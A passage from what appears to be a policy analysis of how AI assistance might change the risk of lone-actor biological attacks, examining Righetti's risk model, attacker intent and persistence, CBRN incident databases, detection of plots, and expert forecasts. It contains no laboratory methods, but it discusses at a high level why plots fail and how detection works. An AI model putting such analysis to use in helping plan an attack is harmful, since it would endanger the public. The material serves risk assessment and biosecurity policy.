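A laboratory trial with graduates could establish only the first of these changes, which accounts for about a third of the total increase when the assumptions are applied in this order. The rest depends on judgements about people outside the trial and about motives. Almost half of the newly capable people have no science degree, and a trial of graduates would provide little evidence about them.

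Operational success does not change in the scenario, even though the AI also helps with planning, because Righetti assumes that two effects roughly cancel. Graduates who need AI to succeed in the laboratory are less exceptional than those who could succeed without it, so they would do worse at the rest of the attack, but the AI's planning help makes up the difference. If an AI system helped only with laboratory work, these graduates' operational success should be lower than in the baseline, and the scenario would overstate the risk.

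The result also depends heavily on which of Righetti's intent rates is right. If the rate for graduates and everyone else were the appendix's one in a billion, and AI doubled it to two in a billion, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.12% to 0.28%, a little over twofold instead of sevenfold. The baseline would hardly change, since PhDs account for most of it.

The ratio between the baseline risk and the scenario risk is less uncertain than either risk alone, because much of the uncertainty is about quantities that are the same in both cases, such as the number of graduates or the chance that a release starts an epidemic. Overestimating one of these raises both risk estimates. The overlap between the two intervals therefore doesn't mean that AI might make no difference.

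Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year in the baseline (interval 146 to 35,000) and 14,000 a year in the scenario (interval about 1,200 to 305,000). He values the difference at about $100 billion a year. The baseline estimate is lower than the 3,750 deaths a year implied by a 0.15% chance of 2.5 million deaths, probably because 2.5 million is the mean of a very skewed range, while 2,000 is the median result of the simulation.

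A median is too low for a decision-maker who wants to count rare disasters in proportion to their size. Righetti assumes that deaths follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long upper tail. Fitting the same kind of distribution to his intervals for expected deaths gives means of about 9,000 a year in the baseline and between 60,000 and 80,000 in the scenario. These means are several times larger than the medians, but the ratio between the two cases changes little.

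### When ability and intent rise together

Righetti also varied the figures for graduates while holding the other two groups constant. Raising graduates' laboratory success to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their intent rate, to one per million, leaves expected deaths below 33,000. With both changes, expected deaths exceed 100,000.

The combined effect is so large because the model multiplies the two factors. At the central values, capable graduates make 1.6 attempts per 1,000 years. Raising laboratory success tenfold increases that to 16, and raising intent 33-fold instead increases it to 52. Making both changes increases it to 520, or about one attempt every two years.

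An intent rate of one per million is extreme: it is more than three times the top of Righetti's own interval for graduates, although it is within the range given by the forecasters who reviewed his model. Even at lower rates, an estimate that assumes AI raises ability but not intent will be too low if the same AI system also makes an attack more attractive. Righetti warns that the error could be large.

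### Whether AI changes intent

Righetti argues for a higher intent rate on the grounds that people are more likely to attempt an attack when they expect it to be easier. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to begin than someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. Because these expectations can be wrong, publicity about AI could have the same effect even if the tools were not very useful, as Sandbrink also warned. Righetti adds that terrorism comes in waves. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than fifteen in the 2010s, so a low rate today doesn't guarantee a low rate later.

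Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, also judge it likely that AI-assisted planning will raise the attempt rate of catastrophic terrorism, as well as its success rate. They count more than biological attacks as catastrophic terrorism. They are moderately confident because planners have already used AI in documented plots. Their confidence is about the direction of the change, not its size, and depends on capable AI reaching non-state actors.

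AI could expand the pool of people capable of a biological attack without changing the total number of attempts, if the people who become capable would otherwise have tried and failed. Evidence that the pool will grow is therefore not enough to show that the attempt rate will rise.

There are several reasons to expect little change. According to the literature Righetti reviews, most terrorists do not try to kill as many people as possible, and many want attention for a cause, which they can get from simpler attacks. A contagious disease could also kill the attacker's own supporters. Lone actors usually choose simple plots. COVID-19 showed the world what an epidemic can do, but it does not seem to have made ISIS or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

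The replies are mostly about lone actors, who have fewer allies to protect and so may care less about the danger to their own side. Some may want to try something because nobody has done it before. Righetti notes that the evidence about ISIS and al-Qaeda may not apply to lone actors.

How much AI changes the number of attempts depends on why biological attacks are rare. If they are rare because they are difficult, making them easier should increase attempts, so this common explanation for the low historical rate is also a reason to worry about AI. If they are rare because almost nobody wants an uncontrollable epidemic, making them easier changes much less. Righetti found many sources that give difficulty as the reason, but he has no measurement of how intent responds when difficulty falls, so his estimate of a doubling is an untested guess.

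There is also disagreement about who has the intent to attack. Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argues in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated". He reasons that a person capable of such an attack today probably has a PhD, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. AI would break this correlation by giving a virologist's skills to a disturbed loner who has the motive but lacks the discipline. Karnofsky, in *Dark Speculation*, similarly describes people with the ability and people with the motive as two groups with little overlap.

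Righetti's intent rates, by contrast, rise with expertise. He gives PhDs ten times the rate of graduates and thirty times the rate of everyone else, because they know the option exists and expect to succeed. Both he and Amodei cite Bruce Ivins, the biodefence researcher suspected of sending the letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Amodei treats Ivins as one of the rare exceptions who become famous because they are so unusual, while Righetti treats him as a reason to give experts a higher rate.

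Both can be right about Ivins, since a few cases can be a high rate in a small group. One case in 25 years among 150,000 people is about 0.27 per million a year, close to Righetti's figure for PhDs. But a rate based on one suspect is very uncertain, and the 2001 attacks did not use a contagious agent, so they are weak evidence about willingness to start an epidemic.

If the 2.6 attempts a year that Righetti's rates imply were spread evenly over all 220 million people in his model, the baseline chance of an epidemic would fall to 0.03% a year. The scenario's gains in laboratory success, with no change in intent, would then raise it to 0.27%, a ninefold increase. Under Righetti's unequal rates, the chance rises only about fourfold, but from a much higher baseline, and the absolute increase is about twice as large. If Amodei is right that skilled people rarely have the motive, the present risk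 is lower than Righetti estimates, and AI would be responsible for a larger share of the future risk.

Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is that AI may be useful for an attack in principle, but the people who could gain most from it may never use it that way. A biological attack could infect the attacker, does not fit the military-style fantasies of many violent people, and is hard to aim at particular victims. It would also take months, even with an AI's guidance, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

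He replies that this is weak protection, because motives change and ideologically motivated terrorists sometimes spend a long time on an attack, as the 9/11 hijackers did. He thinks attacks probably wouldn't start as soon as they become widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one across millions of people over several years. He also argues that even an extremely rare motive would need to appear only once to lead to an attack.

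This last argument shows why a small intent rate is not enough for safety, but it doesn't show that the risk is high. The risk depends on how small the rate is and whether the person with the motive also has the persistence. The 9/11 hijackers are weak evidence about lone actors, since an organisation chose, funded and directed them. The objection about patience also makes trials harder to interpret. If would-be attackers are less disciplined than the graduates who volunteer for a study, an AI system that helps 10% of the volunteers would help a smaller share of the attackers. But a large enough speed-up would make patience less important.

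### People who are already able

In Righetti's scenario, AI doubles PhDs' laboratory success rate, a gain of 20 percentage points, and raises graduates' rate elevenfold, a gain of 10 points. The newly capable PhDs are more likely than the newly capable graduates to intend an attack and to complete the rest of it. They make up 2% of the newly capable people but 12% of the added attempts.

Even this may understate PhDs' importance, because Righetti assumes that an epidemic kills the same number of people whoever starts it. If epidemics started by PhDs killed three times as many, PhDs would account for about 30% of the added deaths. Righetti suggests that future work could vary the death toll by type of actor. But the doubling of PhDs' success is also an assumption, so these shares illustrate how the model works and don't measure AI's effect on experts.

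*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Experts in neighbouring fields may also use AI to fill the gaps between specialities. If so, AI would help some of Righetti's "graduates" much more than others, since the group includes both engineers and biologists with bachelor's degrees. A trial that recruited mainly biologists could overestimate the gain for all 20 million.

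According to the same review, organised groups would probably turn information into practical ability more easily than lone actors, because they can pool skills and equipment. Safeguards on an AI model are less effective against insiders, who may already have legitimate access and can get around checks that would stop an outsider.

Righetti's model leaves out groups and states, so the rise from 89,000 to 981,000 capable individuals does not measure their contribution. Adding them would require different inputs. An intent rate per million people would make little sense for states, because there are very few of them and their decisions depend on strategy and deterrence. The review's claim that even a modest gain for states could matter more in absolute terms is plausible, but the review gives no numbers that could be used to estimate the effect.

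*Who Should We Fear More* found that weak actors become the more likely source of an attack as the number of necessary steps falls. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) applies this idea to ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, and concludes that it could make four of seven steps easier. This is a subjective judgement about whether the tool could help, and it doesn't establish how much it would help or who would benefit. If only trained people can use a design tool well, it mainly helps those who were already closest to being able to carry out an attack.

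Righetti's second scenario adds more dangerous pathogens to the first, which raises the maximum harm an attack could cause. The number of people capable of an attack stays at 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, to 1.3%. But median expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, with an interval from about 4,000 to 985,000.

### Comparison with cyberattacks

Researchers who model cyberattacks face a similar problem, because AI may produce more attacks as well as better ones. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, measure the two effects separately. Their "volume uplift" is the number of attackers multiplied by the number of attempts each makes in a year, with AI, divided by the same product without AI:

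$$\text{Volume uplift} = \frac{N_{\text{actors}}^{\text{AI}} \times N_{\text{attempts}}^{\text{AI}}}{N_{\text{actors}}^{\text{baseline}} \times N_{\text{attempts}}^{\text{baseline}}}$$

Their "efficacy uplift" is the probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the probability without it. If the damage per successful attack stays the same, multiplying the two ratios gives the total increase in risk.

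Here "actors" means people who carry out attacks, not Righetti's $A$ or the capable population. The number of capable people rises elevenfold in his scenario, but the volume uplift is about 2, because he doubles the intent rate for most people and attempts rise from about 2.6 to 5.2 a year. The share of attempts by people who could succeed rises from one in 330 to one in 92, which is an efficacy uplift of about 3.5. Multiplied together, the two uplifts give the sevenfold increase in risk.

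Murray and colleagues divide a total increase among its factors in proportion to their logarithms. By that method, about 35% of the increase in Righetti's scenario comes from volume (more people trying) and 65% from efficacy. If intent did not change, volume uplift would be exactly 1, however many people became capable.

Murray and colleagues applied their method to nine kinds of cyberattack. AI increased the number of attacks in most of them, with the largest increases for phishing and data breaches. No single factor explained the increase in risk across all nine, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. They also note that higher success rates may attract new attackers, the same interaction between ability and intent that Righetti describes.

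The comparison between cybercrime and biological attacks has limits. A criminal can send thousands of phishing messages in a week and quickly see what works, while a biological attempt takes months and may be the person's only one. Attempts per attacker should therefore matter even less in biology, unless AI shortens the work enough for people to try again. A higher success rate also gives criminals a financial reason to take up cybercrime, but there is no clear equivalent for people who want to start an epidemic.

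Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Most of the estimates come from AI models simulating experts. Nine human specialists also assessed one of the scenarios, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities of success. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantity estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. Some of this may be because probabilities, unlike numbers of attackers, cannot exceed one.

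## What past plots show about planning time and failure

The effect of a speed-up depends on when would-be attackers stop trying. That timing is hard to observe because people who give up after a few weeks usually leave no public record. Righetti bases an estimate on past terrorist plots, most of which did not involve biology.

### How long plotters keep going

Rose Hadshar, a researcher whose case database Righetti uses, read public accounts of terrorist plots and estimated how many months each took to plan. In Righetti's summary of these cases, 46–58% of plotters were still active at three months, 37–64% at six, 5–45% at twelve and 5–25% at twenty-four. These ranges cannot all describe the same cases, because the upper figure rises from 58% at three months to 64% at six, and anyone active at six months was also active at three.

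An appendix gives different figures for two sets of cases. The first has 13 plots since the Second World War involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The second has 14 plots by lone actors since September 2001, mostly with explosives. The last column shows the rule Righetti eventually adopts.

| Still active after | CBRN plots | Lone-actor plots | Righetti's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
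| 3 months | 46% | 67% | 32% |
| 6 months | 38% | 33% | 16% |
| 12 months | 23% | 7% | 8% |
| 24 months | 8% | 7% | 4% |

With 13 cases, one plot is worth almost eight percentage points, and the 8% at twenty-four months is a single plot.

Hadshar had to look beyond biology because there are so few biological plots. START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, maintains a database of CBRN events involving non-state actors (Binder 2025, *Foundational Datasets*). Of its 593 events from 1990 to 2024, only 22% involved a biological agent. About half of those involved toxins, which are poisons and cannot spread from person to person.

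Plot length is also an imperfect measure of persistence. A bomber who attacks after two months might have continued for longer if the bombing had required it. Similarly, arrests end plots that people might have continued. If ten people start a plot, police arrest four in the first month, and two others give up in the second, four are still active at three months. That is 40% of the original ten, but 67% of the six who weren't arrested. Righetti therefore treats the appendix figures as minimums. His model also counts arrests separately as operational failures, so treating arrested people as quitters would count the arrests twice.

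People also seem to plan for longer when an attack is harder. *Sequencing Terrorists' Precursor Behaviors* (Smith, Gruenewald and colleagues) used US federal court cases from 1980 to 2016 to measure the time between the first known preparatory act and the actual or intended attack. The median was 108 days and the mean was 310. Among the least sophisticated attacks, 49% took 20 days or less to plan and 9% took 286 days or more. Among the most sophisticated, 6% took 20 days or less and 41% took 286 days or more. The short planning times of simple plots are therefore weak evidence about how long somebody would pursue a biological weapon. People who choose difficult attacks may also be more patient to begin with.

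People who quit early never enter a database, which creates a bias in the other direction. If many do, would-be attackers are less persistent on average than the recorded plots suggest. The length of a plot can also exaggerate the effort that went into it. In the federal cases, 44% of the dated preparatory acts took place in the last month before the attack and 67% in the last three months, so somebody who planned for nine months may have done little in the first six.

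Righetti's second method used a dataset of lone-actor attacks in North America and Europe that records what each attacker did to prepare. He judged how much effort each kind of preparation took and found that the share of attackers who did it roughly halved at each step up in effort, from 80% to 40% to 20%. He tentatively matched those steps to one, two and four months of work. As a rough check, he looked at how quickly people abandon diets, New Year's resolutions and online courses. In one study, about half of the people were still keeping their resolutions after six months, but these were self-reports, and keeping a resolution is much easier than continuing a weapons project.

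### The halving rule

Righetti's rule is that the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles. It starts from everyone who invests at least a month. If $t$ is the time in months, the share willing to continue for at least that long is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{t}$$

This gives the 32%, 16%, 8% and 4% in the table, apart from rounding. Half of the people who invest one month stop before the end of the second month. Righetti's 90% credible intervals are wide: 20–60% at three months, 7–40% at six, 2–30% at twelve and 1–20% at twenty-four. He applies the same rule to biologists and novices, and stops at two years because a science graduate who studied biology for longer would be becoming an expert.

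If success takes a fixed amount of time, then under the rule, halving that time doubles the number of people who last long enough. Of 100 people who put in a month, about 8 would finish a task that takes a year and about 17 would finish one that takes six months. The absolute gain is larger for shorter tasks. Cutting 24 months to 12 adds about 4 people per 100, while cutting six months to three adds about 17.

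The rule does not cover people who stop within the first month. If the same pattern held there, about twice as many people would reach two weeks as reach a month. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt once it reaches two weeks, so they would record about twice as many attempts as Righetti for the same population.

The effect of a speed-up is uncertain because persistence is uncertain. Righetti's range for the rule is 35% to 70% of people remaining after each doubling of planning time. Halving the time needed would multiply the number who last long enough by only 1.4 if 70% remain, and by almost three if 35% remain. His two sets of cases differ by even more than this range.

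| Time needed falls from | CBRN plots | Lone-actor plots | Righetti's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months to 12 | 3 times as many | No change | 2 times as many |
| 12 months to 6 | 1.7 times | About 5 times | 2 times |
| 6 months to 3 | 1.2 times | 2 times | 2 times |

Each figure depends on one or two plots, so differences this large are unsurprising. Righetti reports that curves of this type fit all of his sources well, but most of those sources have only two to four data points, and many falling curves would fit that few points.

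There is still reason to expect roughly this shape. If some would-be attackers are casual and others are dedicated, the casual ones drop out first and those who remain are increasingly hard to discourage. Under the rule, someone who has lasted one month has a 50% chance of lasting another month, and someone who has lasted a year has a 50% chance of lasting another year. If the same fraction dropped out every month instead, a group that fell to 32% of its original size by the third month would have almost nobody left after two years.

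The federal cases offer a partial check because they report people who acted alone separately. About 44% of those incidents took at least 96 days to plan, and 23% took at least 286 days. So about half of the plots that took at least 96 days also took at least 286, three times as long, whereas under the rule a third would have. At that rate of decline, halving the time needed would increase the number of people who last long enough by about half instead of doubling it. That increase is within Righetti's range, but these durations also reflect how long the attacks took to prepare, and prosecutors rarely see the people who gave up.

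Righetti's rule implies less persistence at three and six months than his case studies show. This is defensible if the records miss most people who quit early, and the specialist forecasts he collected also implied less persistence. His central figure is a compromise between sources with different biases, so the doubling it implies is better treated as a rough estimate than as a measurement.

### How often attempts succeed

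In the 2024 edition of the START database, Righetti counts 581 attempts to obtain a CBRN weapon, of which 263 (45%) succeeded. Individuals acting alone succeeded in 21 of 82 attempts (26%), and attempts to obtain biological agents succeeded in 26 of 130 cases (20%). Of the 48 individuals who sought biological agents, 10 (21%) succeeded. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 34%.

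The events Righetti counts as successes are probably those in which somebody used an agent or tried to, which may not be quite how he describes them. He counts 263 successes, 26 of them biological. Binder counts a similar number of attacks or attempted attacks among the 593 events in the newer edition: 284, of which 28 are biological. If Righetti is counting the same kind of event, he treats a person who obtained an agent but never tried to use it as a failure, and the true rate of acquisition is higher than 45%.

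Neither reading gives the chance of causing an epidemic. Many of the biological cases involved toxins, and every biological attack or attempted attack since 2011 has used only toxins. Most of the attacks were chemical, and Binder finds 546 known deaths from CBRN effects across all 35 years, though the toll of some attacks is unknown.

Righetti warns that such databases probably contain a larger share of successes than of failures, because attacks are public and abandoned plans usually are not. START's *Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN) Database*, an earlier version of the collection, was meant to include failed attempts, plots and even "proto-plots", but researchers can record only those that somebody reported. All 22 anti-abortion events in the current database are attacks, compared with 2 of the 22 right-wing events. Anti-abortion extremists may have chosen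 very easy attacks, but it is also likely that the plots they abandoned left no trace.

The effect on the success rate could be large. If the database contained 90% of the successes by individuals seeking biological agents but only 30% of the failures, the 10 successes and 38 failures on record would imply about 11 successes and 127 failures in total. The success rate would then be 8% instead of 21%. Nobody knows the real reporting rates, so this example shows only how sensitive the success rate is to them.

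There is even less data on people giving up. Binder finds only 32 CBRN plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, about 5% of all events. If the halving rule holds, two-thirds of the people who invest a month stop before the end of the third month, so most quitting must go unrecorded or be recorded as something else.

At least 12 of those 32 abandoned plots led to a later plot with conventional weapons, which supports Righetti's suggestion that easier alternatives draw people away from biology. An AI tool that sped up the biological work might keep some such plotters from switching. Binder thinks many successful conventional attackers may also have considered a CBRN weapon first. If so, more people have considered these weapons than the database records, and most of them gave up on the idea early.

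### Disclosure and detection

Would-be attackers can also fail because somebody finds out. Righetti cites three studies of how often lone actors reveal their plans. In one, 26% disclosed specific intentions, and in another, 21% shared some details of the planned attack. In the third, 76% "leaked" in some way, but that study defined leaking much more broadly, so the results do not necessarily conflict.

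Righetti uses the two lower figures to argue that at most about three-quarters of lone actors would succeed operationally. This assumes that every plot fails if the attacker discloses specific plans. But disclosure rates are a poor substitute for detection rates, because the person who hears about a plan may not believe it or report it, and police can discover a plot that nobody has disclosed.

Time to arrest is a more direct measure, but it differs from planning time because the period before arrest can include several attacks. Smith, Roberts and colleagues (2014), in *Patterns of Lone Actor Terrorism in the United States*, found that lone actors stayed free for more than 1,900 days on average between their first preparatory act and their arrest, compared with 370 days for members of groups. But they found no difference in planning time between the two.

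A few serial attackers may account for much of the average. Lone actors made up 6% of the terrorists in the study but were responsible for 65 of its 264 incidents. If the 6% refers to the 314 people under indictment, there were only about 19 lone actors, averaging more than three incidents each. One person who avoided arrest for fifteen years would account for nearly 300 days of the 1,900-day average. Righetti reports that 80% of lone actors stayed free for more than a year, which is better evidence that they often avoid arrest for a long time. That figure still covers only people the authorities eventually caught, and Righetti cautions that it is unclear how much illegal activity they carried out in that time.

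### Whether faster plots are harder to discover

If AI shortens a plot, there may be less time for anyone to notice it. Suppose a plotter has a 5% chance of being discovered each month. The chance of going undiscovered is 54% over twelve months and 74% over six. Halving the time would also double the number of people who persist long enough to finish. Together, these effects would multiply the number of successful plots by about 2.7.

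That calculation assumes that discovery depends on how many months pass, but it could depend instead on what people do in those months. In that case, if AI lets a person finish the same activities in half the time, others have just as many chances to notice, and the extra gain disappears. Smith and colleagues hypothesised that plots fail more often when they take longer and when they involve more preparatory acts.

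The differences between ideological groups in the federal cases don't point to a simple effect of time.

| Incidents by ideology | Planned for 96 days or more | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | 78% | 24% |
| Al-Qaeda-inspired | 76% | 75% |
| Far right | 47% | 40% |
| Environmental | 29% | 22% |
| Islamic State-inspired | 19% | 75% |

Far-left and al-Qaeda-inspired plots took similar amounts of time, but al-Qaeda-inspired plots failed three times as often. Plots inspired by Islamic State were the least likely to take 96 days or more, yet they failed just as often as al-Qaeda-inspired ones. Planning time may still matter, because differences in when the groups were active, what kinds of attack they attempted and how much police attention they attracted could have hidden its effect. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to compare similar plots from the same period that differed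 mainly in length.

The comparison between lone actors and groups gives some support to the view that plotters' activity matters more than their planning time. Lone actors planned for about as long as groups but stayed free for much longer, and they averaged 2.5 recorded preparatory acts per incident, compared with 8.4 for groups. Many of the groups' extra acts were meetings, which give the police a chance to infiltrate. But investigators may simply have found a smaller share of lone actors' preparatory acts.

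An estimate of AI's effect should therefore not assume that a speed-up also reduces detection. In the example, the increase is 2.7-fold if discovery depends entirely on time and twofold if it depends entirely on activity. The records are not good enough to choose between them.

### A rich group that failed

Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and staff than any lone actor in Righetti's model. It spent $60 million on weapons, from a fortune of between $500 million and $2 billion, adjusted for inflation. The cult tried several times to produce biological weapons and failed. It then gave up on them and made a chemical weapon, which it used in its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

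The cult's failure is good evidence that money and determination were not enough. Righetti cites a study by Danzig and colleagues suggesting that the cult lacked tacit knowledge. If that is right, an AI assistant that could diagnose mistakes might have helped a group that had the money to keep trying, but it would have been a poor substitute for practice.

Aum Shinrikyo also shows that a long effort does not necessarily have a high chance of success. The group's chance of success may have been rising slowly over time, in which case a large speed-up could have brought it to success, or it may have levelled off near zero, in which case the group would have failed at any speed. We cannot tell which from a single case. The cult's failure also does not establish that a lone actor must fail, since a skilled individual may be more capable than a large organisation without the right specialists.

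### What the record leaves out

Event counts overstate the number of independent cases because some groups attacked repeatedly, and one group's successes and failures mostly show what that group could do. In the START database, Aum Shinrikyo produced the first of three surges of attacks, followed by al-Qaeda in Iraq (2007) and Islamic State (2014 to 2017). One group in China accounts for 22 events in 1998 alone. At least 43% of all attacks took place in or near an active insurgency, where fighters may have territory and supplies that a lone actor lacks.

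Ideologically motivated CBRN events have generally declined since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten. A new wave could reverse the decline.

START's researchers use only public sources. A third of the people in their companion database of individuals operated in the United States, a share that Binder attributes mainly to the openness of American courts. Even in the United States, Righetti notes, local authorities have no general duty to report ideologically motivated crimes that they prevent. If unreported attempts failed more often than recorded ones, the true success rate is lower than the recorded rate. Raising the count of attempts without also lowering the success rate would then overstate the expected number of successes.

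The databases also contain little about why people failed. Binder concludes that the actors generally lacked significant chemical or biological skills, but the education of 393 of the 541 individuals is unknown. These gaps make it hard to tell how many people failed because they lacked knowledge, which AI might supply, and how many failed because of carelessness, loss of interest or police work.

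Almost all of these plots also took place before capable AI assistants existed, and many before recent advances in biology made laboratory work easier. Better tools could shorten the work and also change how long people persist. Two months without progress is a good reason to stop, so people may carry on longer if an assistant keeps solving their problems. Suppose that AI cuts a twelve-month task to six months and also makes people more persistent, so that 57% instead of 50% remain after each doubling of time. The share who last long enough would then rise nearly threefold, from 8% to about 24%, whereas the shorter task alone would only double it.

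## What experts and forecasters estimate

Records of past plots are so incomplete that researchers have also asked specialists for estimates. Righetti looked for published estimates of how often novices would succeed at the laboratory work and found only one with explicit numbers. In that 2024 assessment for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, twelve experts estimated that novices would succeed 0–5% of the time and highly skilled individuals 55–75% of the time.

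The ranges stand for the verbal labels "remote" for novices and "likely" for skilled individuals. They are enough to rank the two groups but too wide to estimate how many people could succeed. For example, 0–5% of 20 million science graduates is anywhere from zero to one million people.

### Forecasts of risk

In 2025, Williams and colleagues published a much larger survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They questioned 46 experts and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Of the experts, 78% had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

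Williams and colleagues asked experts for the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how it would change in thirteen scenarios, each with a different advance in AI. The median expert's starting forecast was 0.3%, or about one such epidemic every 330 years. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living virus.

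The 0.3% is not directly comparable with Righetti's baseline of 0.15%, which covers only attacks by lone actors but includes epidemics that kill as few as 10,000 people.

The troubleshooting test raised the forecast more than the laboratory result did. This is odd because a model could answer questions as well as virologists and still be little help to a novice in the laboratory, whereas the laboratory scenario assumes that half of novices succeed. The experts may have expected a model that passed the test to help trained people too, or the difference may be noise in a small sample.

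Righetti's model gives a result similar to the estimated rise to 1.25% if half of non-experts could make a virus. With a laboratory success rate of 50% for science graduates and everything else at its baseline value, the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 1.7%. The risk stays that low in his model because very few graduates would ever try.

The experts also expected safeguards to remove about nine-tenths of the increase. Their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if the most capable models stayed proprietary and had protections against "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its safeguards), and the law also required makers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. This forecast assumes the measures work as described, and it doesn't cover a world in which anyone can download an equally capable model and remove its safeguards.

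### Forecasts of AI progress

Most of the experts expected AI to reach the capabilities in the scenarios between 2030 and 2040. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to an article carried by Wish Pittsburgh. The median respondent thought AI would not match the best team of virologists until after 2030, but Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. They think models had probably also passed a second threshold, giving strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

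The experts' 1.5% forecast for 2028 assumed a world in which AI passed the test, and they may have imagined it could do much else too, so 1.5% should not automatically become their forecast now. If models can pass while giving novices little practical help, passing is a weaker warning sign than the experts assumed.

A later survey gives this some support. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. The median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The two surveys asked different people, so the comparison is imperfect. But if specialists had really believed the test result raised the risk fivefold, the later forecasts should have been higher.

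### How persistence and success combine

Williams and colleagues also asked how long lone would-be attackers would keep trying and how likely they were to succeed after a given time. In Righetti's main text, the median estimates are 35% investing at least three months, 15% at least six, 5% at least twelve and 1% at least twenty-four. For science graduates, the median estimated chance of success was 0.8% after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve.

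Righetti combines the two sets of answers in the same way as the time-based model. The table shows the result for 10,000 graduates who start an attempt, assuming that each has the chance of success at the last point they reached and that nobody succeeds in under three months.

| Time invested | People | Chance of success | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 6,500 | 0% | 0 |
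| 3–6 months | 2,000 | 0.8% | 16 |
| 6–12 months | 1,000 | 3.5% | 35 |
| 12 months or more | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| All | 10,000 | | 86 |

The overall success rate is 0.86%, close to the 1% that Righetti reports from the survey. He also reports that people who invest at least six months account for 85% of the expected successes, close to the table's 81%, and that people who invest at least twelve months account for 63%, well above the table's 41%.

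The discrepancy probably comes from the persistence figures, because an appendix to Righetti's study gives different medians for what appears to be the same survey. In those medians, 50% of would-be attackers last three months, 20–25% last six and 8% last twelve. The next table shows the calculation with each set of figures and the same chances of success. The last two rows use the low and high ends of the appendix's ranges for experts' answers.

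| Persistence figures used | Still trying at 3, 6 and 12 months | Overall success rate | Successes from 6 months or more | Successes from 12 months or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medians, main text | 35%, 15%, 5% | 0.9% | 81% | 41% |
| Experts' medians, appendix | 50%, 20%, 8% | 1.2% | 80% | 46% |
| Superforecasters' medians, appendix | 50%, 25%, 8% | 1.4% | 85% | 41% |
| Righetti's halving rule | 32%, 16%, 8% | 1.0% | 87% | 58% |
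| Experts, low end | 20%, 8%, 2% | 0.4% | 78% | 31% |
| Experts, high end | 72%, 46%, 27% | 2.8% | 92% | 68% |

The share from people who last at least six months stays between 78% and 92%, so it does not depend much on how persistent would-be attackers are. The share from people who last a year ranges from 31% to 68%, and none of the printed medians gives 63%. I would rely on the six-month figure and treat the one-year figure as roughly half.

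### Whom AI would have to help

Righetti infers from these figures that, to raise novices' success rate much, AI must help people who now stop after three to six months. He considers this a fairly high bar for an AI system.

The survey medians support him if the tool speeds up the work. If AI halves the time needed, people who stop after three months have the 3.5% chance of success that used to take six months, and people who stop after six months have a 7% chance. Expected successes in the first table then rise from 86 to at least 175, and about 60% of that gain comes from people who stop between three and six months. People who last a year gain only as much as the success curve rises after twelve months. Some of those who now quit before three months would add a few more successes.

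The most persistent people are only 5% of those who start, so even if AI made all of them succeed, the overall success rate would rise by less than five percentage points. Righetti's main scenario requires a rise of ten points. For that to happen, about 31% of everyone who lasts at least three months would have to succeed, which is more than four times the rate the median respondent gave for a full year of work without stronger AI.

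This is a problem for Righetti's scenario, which he defines by a hypothetical three-month trial in which AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to do the laboratory work. He then raises the success rate of all graduates by ten points. By the survey medians, only 35% of would-be attackers would keep going for three months. If their success rate rose by ten points and the others' didn't change, the overall rate would rise by 3.5 points. A ten-point overall rise would require a much larger gain among people who carry on for longer, or an AI system that also stops people from giving up.

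A smaller increase could come entirely from people who last a year. If AI tripled their success rate from 7% to 21% and helped nobody else, expected successes would still rise from 86 to 156. So the inference that AI must also help people who stop early holds for a tenfold increase in novices' success, but not for a doubling.

It also depends on estimates of the chance of success after each length of time, which varied by several orders of magnitude among respondents. If the chance of success after three months were 3.5% instead of 0.8%, with the later figures unchanged, people who stop between three and six months would account for half of the successes. The medians for persistence and success may also come from different respondents, so the combined result may not match any one respondent's view.

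### The review of Righetti's model

In March and April 2025, Righetti asked six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters to review his six-factor model. He chose the experts partly for their differing views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters based on the quality of their answers in its survey. Righetti advised the reviewers to spend about five hours on the review and paid each expert $1,000 and each superforecaster $400.

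The reviewers read a draft with Righetti's reasoning and gave a low and a high estimate for each factor. They then saw the result the model calculated from these estimates and gave a final estimate, which could differ from the model's. Afterwards they read a summary of everyone's answers and could revise their own.

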